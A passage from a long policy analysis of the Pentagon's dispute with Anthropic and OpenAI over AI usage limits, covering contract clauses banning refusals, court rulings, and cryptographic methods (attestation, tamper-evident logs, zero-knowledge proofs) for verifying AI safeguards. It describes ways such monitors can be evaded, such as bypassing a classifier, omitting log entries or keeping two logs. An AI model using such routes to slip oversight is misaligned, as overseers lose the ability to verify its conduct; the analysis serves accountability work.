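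This is the best argument for relying on technical safeguards, and it is persuasive when a request is plainly illegal and a classifier can recognise it. Purchased data is a harder case because the government thinks it can legally use the data and no court has decided otherwise. To protect the people in that data, the classifier has to be stricter than the government's reading of the law, so it would block something the contract appears to allow. Tillipman asks which provision controls in that case, the vendor's right to run its safeguards or the customer's right to any lawful use.

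Suppose a military command is preparing to send troops to an American city. An analyst uploads a file of purchased phone location data and asks which phones were at three recent protests, and which of their owners might threaten the troops. OpenAI's classifier blocks the request. The command's lawyer then writes that the search is lawful because the Department bought the data legally, nobody is following anyone over time, and the purpose is to protect soldiers.

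OpenAI could reply that the March 2 language bans deliberately monitoring Americans through purchased data, and the lawyer could answer that one search is not monitoring. Both could also quote the sentence that grants "all lawful purposes". OpenAI would say that any use must be consistent with "safety and oversight protocols", and that its classifier is one of them. The lawyer would say that "well-established" protocols are the Department's own, and that protecting troops is an "operational requirement".

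The outcome then depends on text that nobody has published:

- If the contract gives priority to the safety stack, the block stays. The Department can ask OpenAI to reconsider, use another company's model or end the contract.
- If the contract gives priority to lawful use, OpenAI has to let the request through or break the contract itself.
- If the contract does not settle the matter, whoever controls the servers decides for the time being. Should OpenAI really run the classifier, the request stays blocked while the lawyers argue. Should the Department be able to bypass it, the analyst gets the list that afternoon and OpenAI is left to complain.

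The last of these outcomes could change if the parties copied the rules for ordinary contracts into the agreement. The Department might then direct OpenAI to remove the block, and the company would have to comply and seek compensation afterwards.

thezvi offers a theory, without vouching for it, that this problem explains why the negotiators fought so hard over wording. On this theory, both sides believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal for a vendor to build safeguards that intentionally refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. If the contract specifically banned a use, the vendor could design its safeguards to stop it, because that use would violate the contract. If the theory is right, the March 2 language restrained the Department on paper and also gave OpenAI a legal basis for a classifier that blocks surveillance through purchased data. That basis would cover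 only what the language prohibits, so the engineers setting the classifier's threshold would need to know what "deliberate" means.

Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Department would expect to win such a dispute. Altman's assurance to employees about refusals suggests it might not, but that assurance would matter much less than a sentence in the contract.

### The draft clause against refusals

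The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to answer this question in a draft clause for AI purchases, published on March 6, 2026. GSA buys goods and services for civilian agencies and runs contracts that other agencies can use. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". If the vendor's own terms conflicted with the clause, the clause would have prevailed.

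Under that wording, the command's lawyer would have had a strong case. OpenAI could have kept blocking requests that the law forbids, but a classifier enforcing a company red line looks very much like a discretionary policy.

The draft's one important exception was that vendors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights. A refusal learned in training might therefore have survived, but vendors would probably have had to disable a separate classifier, which engineers can switch off without touching the model. For a company like OpenAI, which relies heavily on classifiers, the exception would have protected trained refusals, the less reliable part of its safeguards.

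The draft would also have made violations harder to find. It required "eyes off" handling, which meant the vendor's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. They also had to record each instance in a log the government could see. An engineer could have sampled prompts for signs of domestic surveillance only if that work fell under one of the two exceptions.

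Companies objected to the ban on refusals and the "any lawful" licence, as well as to much else in the draft, and GSA gave way. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the June 17 redraft removed both provisions. The new licence covered only the purposes of the particular contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. The three lawyers had warned in March that the removed provisions were among the biggest practical problems for suppliers whose products have built-in guardrails.

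GSA issued the final clause on September 28 as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its regulations before completing a formal rule. The clause took effect on October 19 for new solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to include the clause in a November 6 update to its main supply contracts. None of the published summaries of the final text mentions that the ban on refusals was restored.

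The government keeps some leverage. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause still overrides a vendor's commercial terms where they conflict with it, and those terms normally include the usage policy. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. A vendor must also notify the government within seven days of a change that materially weakens its guardrails.

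Vendors must also use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said officials could interpret this requirement broadly, which leaves "a little bit of room" to try to coerce a vendor. He still considered the final version much less open to political abuse than the drafts. An official who disliked a refusal could perhaps call it a failure of objectivity, but the official would have had a far stronger argument under the March draft.

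The clause applies to contracts that GSA administers, so it does not cover the Pentagon's own agreements for classified networks. If the Pentagon wanted to ban refusals there, it could negotiate similar wording with each vendor, and the public might not find out.

### When Microsoft withdrew its services

Vendors sometimes act against a military customer. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

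Journalists prompted the decision. On August 6, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The system collected millions of calls made each day in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*. That February, the Associated Press had described the ministry's use of Azure in the war, as The New Arab notes. Microsoft employees were also protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military.

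On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. It also said its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to the unit, including cloud storage and AI services.

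Microsoft cited quite limited evidence. According to WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025), Smith said the company had found support for parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company can learn how much storage a customer uses, and where, without opening any files. This information can support someone else's detailed allegation, but it would not by itself show whether the files were intercepted calls.

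Microsoft's withdrawal also came late, 50 days after the first report in August. Within days of that report, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract of the Guardian's coverage published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The unit did lose tools it had been using, but there is no sign that it had to delete the recordings or stop collecting calls. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reported that Microsoft's cybersecurity services to Israel continued.

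Even this partial success would be hard to repeat at the Pentagon. Microsoft learned what the unit was doing because insiders talked to reporters, and anyone who did the same about a classified American system would risk prison. Microsoft could also rely on its own terms, which banned the surveillance whether or not Israeli law allowed it. Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. A vendor that has agreed to "all lawful purposes" has given up some of that choice, and would first have to show that the surveillance was illegal or that a specific clause prohibited it.

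Microsoft could disable the services itself. Anthropic had no means of shutting down Claude Gov on the Department's systems, so it could only have asked the Department to stop using it.

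## Should a vendor be able to stop a government's use of its model?

Microsoft cut off storage and AI services to an intelligence unit that apparently had time to move its recordings elsewhere. The power to stop a model while soldiers were relying on it would be much more dangerous. Vendors can also influence military use by refusing to sell or by setting conditions on a sale, and hardly anyone disputes their right to refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues the Pentagon's side for the conservative America First Policy Institute, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about conditions, which Hegseth regarded as a veto.

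### The Pentagon's case

Americans elect a president, who commands the armed forces through officials and officers. Congress can question those people and cut their budgets, and an officer who gives an unlawful order can face a court-martial. Voters did not elect Dario Amodei and cannot remove him if they dislike the limits he sets. Hegseth wrote in a February 27 post that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would decide the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the post in full.

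This argument does not depend on trusting the present administration. Suppose the owners of an AI company opposed defending an American ally and could switch off their model while that ally was under attack. Many people who like Anthropic's red lines would be appalled, yet a company would need the same power to enforce a red line.

The Pentagon also argues that a tool that may stop working in the middle of an operation is dangerous, whatever the reason. In a memo of March 2, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat. He added that the model could "drift", degrading as the company introduced new data, and that the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael was wrong about the engineering, since Claude Gov does not change after delivery and Anthropic cannot access it. But officers have to plan around what their equipment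 will do. They can find another tool if a model refuses a task in an exercise, but if it first refuses while missiles are in the air, people may die before anyone finds a substitute.

Michael said the risk grew in stages. By his account, Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an "approval role" in operations. It then used the negotiations for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally it questioned a use of Claude during active operations. The complaint about the press was unrelated to whether the software would work, and it later hurt the government's case in court.

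The complaint about the operation is more substantial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the appeals court in Washington media reports that identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports also said the company had raised concerns with Palantir. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make Claude stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei gave an assurance that he had no objection, but a commander planning the next raid might still have wanted a firmer guarantee.

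### The call for an exception

Michael says the "approval role" was the real-time call that Anthropic's leaders proposed on December 4, 2025, for exceptions to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the proposal as an offer to permit exceptions. Anthropic may therefore have seen it as a concession, because an emergency exception loosens a ban, while Michael took it to mean that an officer under attack would have to call a company for permission.

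Michael was right to object to that design, even if he misjudged the motive. The executive who answered would know less about the battle than the caller and could not check the caller's description of it, so an officer could get approval just by making the emergency sound urgent enough. The call could delay a legitimate defence, and it would do little to stop someone determined to misuse the model.

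### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's first defence is that it asked for little, having agreed to drop all but two of its usage restrictions. The Department had operated under both for some time, and during that time its counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Department had identified a supply chain risk before March 2, 2026.

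Anthropic also said its limits on use reflected what its models could do. In an email to Michael on January 15, Amodei wrote that the proposals were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Department ran its operations. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can publish a maximum speed without commanding the air force. Both sides were worried about reliability. The Pentagon feared that Claude would fail to act when ordered, Anthropic feared that it would act wrongly with nobody checking, and the same model could do both.

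The reliability argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But its main objection was that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, and a more accurate model would make that problem worse. It also told the court that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company may hold such values and set its terms of sale by them, but they are political and moral judgements, as the Pentagon said.

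Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular mission or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, which makes it hard to argue that the company was exploiting the military's dependence on its technology.

An election gives officials the authority to make military decisions, but it does not oblige every company to supply whatever they want. The argument that vendors should defer to elected officials also assumes that somebody can hold those officials to account afterwards. But the government's legal reasoning for buying Americans' location data is still secret, and no court has tested it. A vendor that refuses to help with such work is not overriding a decision that voters were able to judge, though its refusal does not give voters a say either.

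### Why enforcement brings the power to interrupt

A vendor that can read prompts, update a classifier and suspend accounts could stop an analyst from tracking people in Ohio, but it could also stop one from tracking incoming missiles. That might happen because the classifier made a mistake, hackers had taken over the vendor's controls, or the vendor's managers had changed their minds about a war. Engineers can restrict who uses the controls, but the controls could still block legitimate requests.

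Cutting off the vendor's access removes most of this danger, but it also leaves the vendor unable to enforce any restrictions. Anthropic won in California partly by proving that it could not enforce its own red lines on the Department's systems.

Training is a partial exception, because a trained refusal keeps working after the vendor hands over the model. The two courts that heard Anthropic's case described its power over Claude in ways that seem to conflict. The California judge found the company "incapable of enforcing" its usage policy through technology. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court in Washington, called it "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

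Anthropic could not interfere with a model that was already running, but it could train the next one to refuse more. The Department could test that model and reject it, but would then have to keep using an ageing one. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas as writing that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". A customer that needs new models frequently therefore depends on the people who train them, regardless of who owns the servers.

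### Possible compromises

A vendor and the Department could agree in advance on what the software will block. The Department would test the rules before deployment, and neither side could change them alone. Officers would then know the model's limits before an operation. This could work well for a rule that software can check, such as one preventing the model from sending instructions directly to a weapon. It would work badly for surveillance, because permitted and prohibited requests can have identical wording. The software would also keep missing the same violations until both sides agreed to fix the rule.

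A vendor that found a breach could address the fear of sudden failure by giving 30 days' notice before shutting the model off. Both sides have already accepted a slow exit in principle, since Trump and Hegseth allowed six months to phase out Claude and Amodei offered to help with the transition. But the delay would harm the people under surveillance, because a unit that made 200 unlawful searches a day could make another 6,000 during the notice period. The vendor could reduce that harm by suspending the offending accounts immediately and leaving everyone else's access alone.

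Control could also go to a third party, such as an inspector general, a judge or a small board with security clearances. Nobody could loosen a filter or shut off the model without that party's agreement. Giving control to an official with public authority would answer the objection that nobody elected the vendor. But an official whom the president can dismiss offers weak protection against the president, and a judge may be too slow for air defence.

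For urgent cases, a better arrangement would let a commander override a block immediately, in his or her own name, and have the third party review the decision afterwards. The commander would not have to call anyone for permission, which would have removed Michael's main objection to the December 4 proposal. But the review would come too late to protect the first victims of an abuse, and it would deter commanders only if the reviewer could impose consequences on them.

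The Department showed little interest in such compromises, at least in its written justification. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures officials had considered. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. The judge inferred from this that accepting the Department's terms would not have protected Anthropic. If a customer so deeply distrusts the people who train its models, the only real remedy is to change suppliers.

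### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic received two notices on March 4 designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different statute, and challenged both on March 9. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, the company had to file in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the newer law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
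|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
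| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation set aside | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August, she held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not such an act. She also found that the Department had broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but he did not do so in his letters.

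Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for protected speech and by giving the company no chance to respond before punishing it. Her evidence of retaliation included Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and the memo's complaints about the press. She concluded that the stated security reasons were probably a pretext. On February 24 Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

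Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Department remained free to choose another vendor. But she struck down Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis.

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin drew the opposite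 conclusion from the model's opacity, reasoning that every vendor's model is a black box and Claude was no riskier than the others.

In September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" its design and operation, and that the statute does not require a bad motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" but accepted that the company had "noble intentions". He thought the Department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

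MeriTalk reports that the opinion also relied on tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users. That looks like weak evidence about a combat system, because the only such refusals described in Lin's ruling came from the commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The majority rejected Anthropic's other claims. It considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth turned the company down on June 3. It found that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It also accepted that, instead of choosing a milder measure, Hegseth could make "a clean break" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) and avoid examining every contractor's use of Claude.

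The courts could disagree about supply chain risk because the two laws are worded differently, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about motive. The government acted a day after Amodei refused its terms in a public statement. That timing fits the D.C. Circuit's account because he refused the terms, and it fits Lin's equally well because he did so publicly. Lin's account also explains why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from non-military dealings with Anthropic, a ban that insisting on an essential contract term would not have required.

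Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deceptive, subversive acts, which would exclude a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its limits. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists four objections, which concern the law's scope, the lack of advance notice, the court's own due process precedents, and retaliation. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit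 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive.

The full court had not announced a decision by early December 2026, so the § 4713 designation remains in force and contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Department. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

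### What Anthropic's bargaining power was worth

Anthropic negotiated from about as strong a position as a vendor could expect. It was the first leading AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks, and commanders were using its model in a war. When Hegseth met Amodei, he said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". Anthropic still could not preserve its two limits. The day before the meeting, news had broken that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27, and Trump announced the ban at 3:47 that afternoon. OpenAI had a deal within hours, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers.

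The punishment was also out of proportion to the contract. Anthropic's 2025 award was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue alone. Even $2 billion would be ten times the award's maximum value. The estimate comes from a party to the lawsuit, and Lin's orders limited the actual losses, but another vendor would have to consider the whole amount when deciding whether to resist.

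Anthropic's bargaining power helped it after the designation. Michael kept negotiating, and in April White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. A vendor with an unusually capable model can evidently survive a dispute with the Pentagon. It is much less clear that it can keep the limits it fought for, because the customer can buy a slightly worse model with fewer conditions, and the vendor's position weakens whenever a competitor catches up.

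The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the position of OpenAI and other vendors more precarious. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it, then running and updating classifiers around a deployed model, as OpenAI says it does, surely counts too. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That goes a little too far, because the Secretary must still find a significant risk and conclude that milder measures are not reasonably available. But the majority did not require much evidence that milder measures were unavailable. OpenAI's safeguards are lawful, but they may last only as long as the Secretary tolerates them.

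### Limits set by neither side

Some careful critics would trust neither the vendor nor the Pentagon. Tillipman and Laperruque, for example, criticise both OpenAI's weak contract terms and the government's power to decide for itself what the law allows.

Former service secretaries and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, also opposed the designation in briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They can oppose the designation without supporting a vendor veto, and Henderson's dissent does not endorse one either.

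Congress, rather than the vendor, could ban a use by statute. The ban would apply whether the model came from Anthropic, Google or xAI, so the Department could not avoid it by switching suppliers. Officers who broke it would answer to public authorities, and no company would need the power to stop an operation. Because legislators answer to voters, this would also meet Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives". But Axios reported in April that Congress was stalling on military AI. And on a classified network, a statute would protect nobody unless someone outside the chain of command could find out that officers had broken it.

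## Can safeguards be proved to work without revealing secrets?

Defenders of technical safeguards argue that an outsider could check them without reading classified prompts, because the computers can produce evidence about their own operation that reveals almost nothing else. Someone outside the chain of command could then confirm that no one had broken a ban on domestic surveillance, without learning what the analysts were working on.

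Take the analyst with the forty million phone locations. Imagine that OpenAI and the Department have agreed to block every request that uses a purchased dataset labelled as including Americans. To convince an outsider that the system kept to this rule for a month, they would have to prove four things:

- The servers were running the approved model, classifier and blocking rule.
- Nobody changed them during the month, for example by raising the classifier's threshold on a Friday evening and restoring it on Monday.
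- The system logged every request, including those it blocked.
- The system treated every logged request as the rule requires.

Tools exist for all four, but some are ready for daily use and others are research prototypes.

### Signed versions

Most of these tools rely on a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, always produces 32 bytes, whatever the file's size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a model that fills hundreds of gigabytes without revealing any of its weights.

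A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed a particular hash. A vendor could sign the hashes of its model, its classifier and the file that sets the thresholds. The Department could then test the package and add its own signature. If the servers were set to load only files with both signatures, neither side could loosen a filter alone.

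The signing methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording the work of AI agents, takes its method from tools that protect ordinary software during delivery and adds trusted timestamps, which make a record hard to backdate. But a valid signature doesn't show that the right person held the key. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites Sigstore, a signing service for software, as evidence that signatures become useful only with reliable identities and records that others can monitor. A secret network has no public records, so the parties would have to agree on who else could monitor its records.

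A signed package also doesn't prove which software is running. An administrator who controls the server could replace the program that checks signatures with one that skips the check.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement of which software is running on it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

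1. The manufacturer puts unique secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. Anyone can then tell whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the basic firmware up to the application.
3. The checker sends the machine a random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and that number, so the operator cannot reuse an old report.
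4. The checker compares the hashes with those of the approved software and accepts the report only if they all match.

The checker also has to know which software a hash stands for. If the source code is open and the build process is exactly repeatable, anyone can rebuild the program and get the same hash. If the filter is secret, someone with a security clearance could rebuild it and vouch for the result.

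Attestation would achieve little if an administrator could alter the filter a minute after the chip signed the report. Confidential computing prevents this by running the software in an enclave, a protected part of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts with a key the operator cannot read. The approved software must also have no back door. Trask and colleagues note that if an enclave accepted remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the hashes had been sent.

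Attestation could give a vendor control over a model running on someone else's hardware. Anthropic could deliver Claude Gov encrypted and release the key only to an enclave whose report showed the approved filter. Removing the filter would change the hash, so the enclave would not get the key and the model would not start. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools as a way to secure the company's model weights and its users' data.

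But a vendor that must release a key every time a server restarts can withhold it, which is close to the "kill switch" that Emil Michael feared. The Department could run the key service itself, but then it could give the key to an enclave with no filter. Confidential computing can enforce either arrangement, but it doesn't determine which one the parties should choose.

AI models can now run under confidential computing with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with the protection on and off on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The protection slowed responses to requests by about 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured systems and 30 to 40 per cent on poorly configured ones, and it slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from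 low figures, but they changed nothing else between paired runs and published the unflattering results too. They did not test whether the protection can withstand an attack. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's older H100 chip does not encrypt its own high-speed memory or its direct links to other H100s, and that the next generation encrypts both.

The closest published experiment to a military filter is in Jin, Duan and colleagues' *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). They put an open-source filter in an enclave with a developer's private AI agent. Each user could get a signed report showing that this exact filter had run before the agent replied. The researchers simulated 210 attacks that altered the filter's code, the report or the reply, and the checks detected every change. The enclave made responses about 34 per cent slower on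 average, and producing a report took a tenth of a second.

One of the filters Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, so a user could receive an unsafe reply with a valid proof that the filter had run on it. They warn against advertising their method as proof of safety, and add that a dishonest developer could study the open-source filter to find ways around it.

*KNOX* (2026) applies attestation to the actions an AI agent takes. A monitor inside the protected system checks each action against a set of rules, allows it only if it passes, and records the verdict. This suits a rule about labelled datasets, because the monitor could block a call to a database of purchased phone records before any data came back. For rules that require judgement, the system asks a separate judge and records the judge's input and answer. The record proves that the judge gave that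 answer, but only separate tests can show how often its answers are right.

### A log that nobody can quietly edit

Whoever runs the server can delete an entry from an ordinary log. A Merkle tree makes such a change detectable by combining the hashes of all the entries into a single hash.

Suppose the Department's system writes 1,048,576 log entries in a day. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. Because 1,048,576 is 2^20, this takes 20 rounds of pairing in total. Changing one word in one entry would change that entry's hash and every hash computed from it, including the root.

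The root is 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so an officer could carry it out of a secure building on a slip of paper. Once an outsider has that day's root, nobody can alter the day's entries without creating a mismatch with it.

An investigator might later obtain a copy of one entry and want to know whether it was in the log. The log's keeper supplies the hash of the neighbouring entry, then the hash of the neighbouring pair, then that of the neighbouring group of four, and so on up the tree. The investigator combines these with the hash of the entry and checks that the result equals the root. The proof needs one hash for each level:

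20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events was about 3 kilobytes.

Together, the 20 hashes cover all the other 1,048,575 entries (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 524,288), but they contain no readable text, and nobody can run the formula backwards to recover any. However, the proof includes a hash of the neighbouring entry alone. If that entry were very predictable, such as a username followed by "allowed" or "blocked", the investigator could hash likely guesses until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

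The proof can't reveal an event that the system never logged. If the software didn't log the analyst's request, there was no entry to alter, and the remaining entries still produce a valid root. A keeper who sorts the entries can prove that a particular one is absent, but an outsider still could not tell whether the analyst never sent the request or the system never recorded it.

Engineers can make omissions harder by putting the logging inside the attested software. The system would save an entry before running the model and return no answer if saving failed. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* studies this step, because a system that confirms a record before the record is safely stored can lose it in a crash. Numbering the entries also helps, since a jump from 4,071 to 4,073 reveals a gap.

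Certificate Transparency, the most successful public log of this kind, also depends on people who look for mistakes. It records the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and *Right to History* says the log now protects billions of them. Website owners have a strong reason to search it for false certificates in their sites' names. On a military network, the analyst who sent an unlawful request has no reason to report a missing entry, and the people in Ohio do not know that the log exists.

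A dishonest keeper could also maintain two logs and show a different one to each inspector. A consistency proof can show that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it, but the inspectors have to compare their roots to discover that they were shown different logs.

Even a complete log covers only the machines that write to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking declared uses of AI from ruling out undeclared ones, which requires accounting for the work done in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. A perfect log of OpenAI's servers would not include what analysts did with other vendors' models or on ordinary computers, so it would be an incomplete record of the Department's surveillance.

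### Proving a computation without showing it

Someone has to compare the log with the rules. A person with a clearance could read a sample of entries, or rerun some of the requests on another copy of the model to see whether the answers match. To convince people who aren't allowed to read the entries, the Department would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

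A language model produces each token (a word or part of a word) through billions of multiplications, additions and simple lookups. The party running the model publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then turns the calculation into equations that hold only if every step was correct. The checker tests random combinations of these equations, and a false step would almost certainly make a test fail.

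A model passes data through a stack of layers. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes the proving job smaller by proving each layer's computation separately. It ties each proof to a commitment to the layer's input and another to its output. The checker confirms that each layer's output matches the next layer's input, so a cheat cannot splice in results from another model.

These proofs used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. By November 2026, Anthropic and its partners had published FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 with a model of 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of machine time. An earlier system, VerInf,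 took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports.

Other designs give up some secrecy or certainty. The design in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a model's whole reply but does not fully hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that checks only a few random paths through the calculation.

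| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof | Does it hide the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB; 17 seconds to check | Yes | Help Net Security |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB; 19 seconds to check | No; about 20,000 proofs could leak them | Solberg |
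| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | About 14 minutes for one pass (projected) | About 83 KB | Yes | Wang |
| Random paths | Llama-2, 7 billion | Milliseconds | Larger than a full cryptographic proof | No | Anchuri and colleagues |

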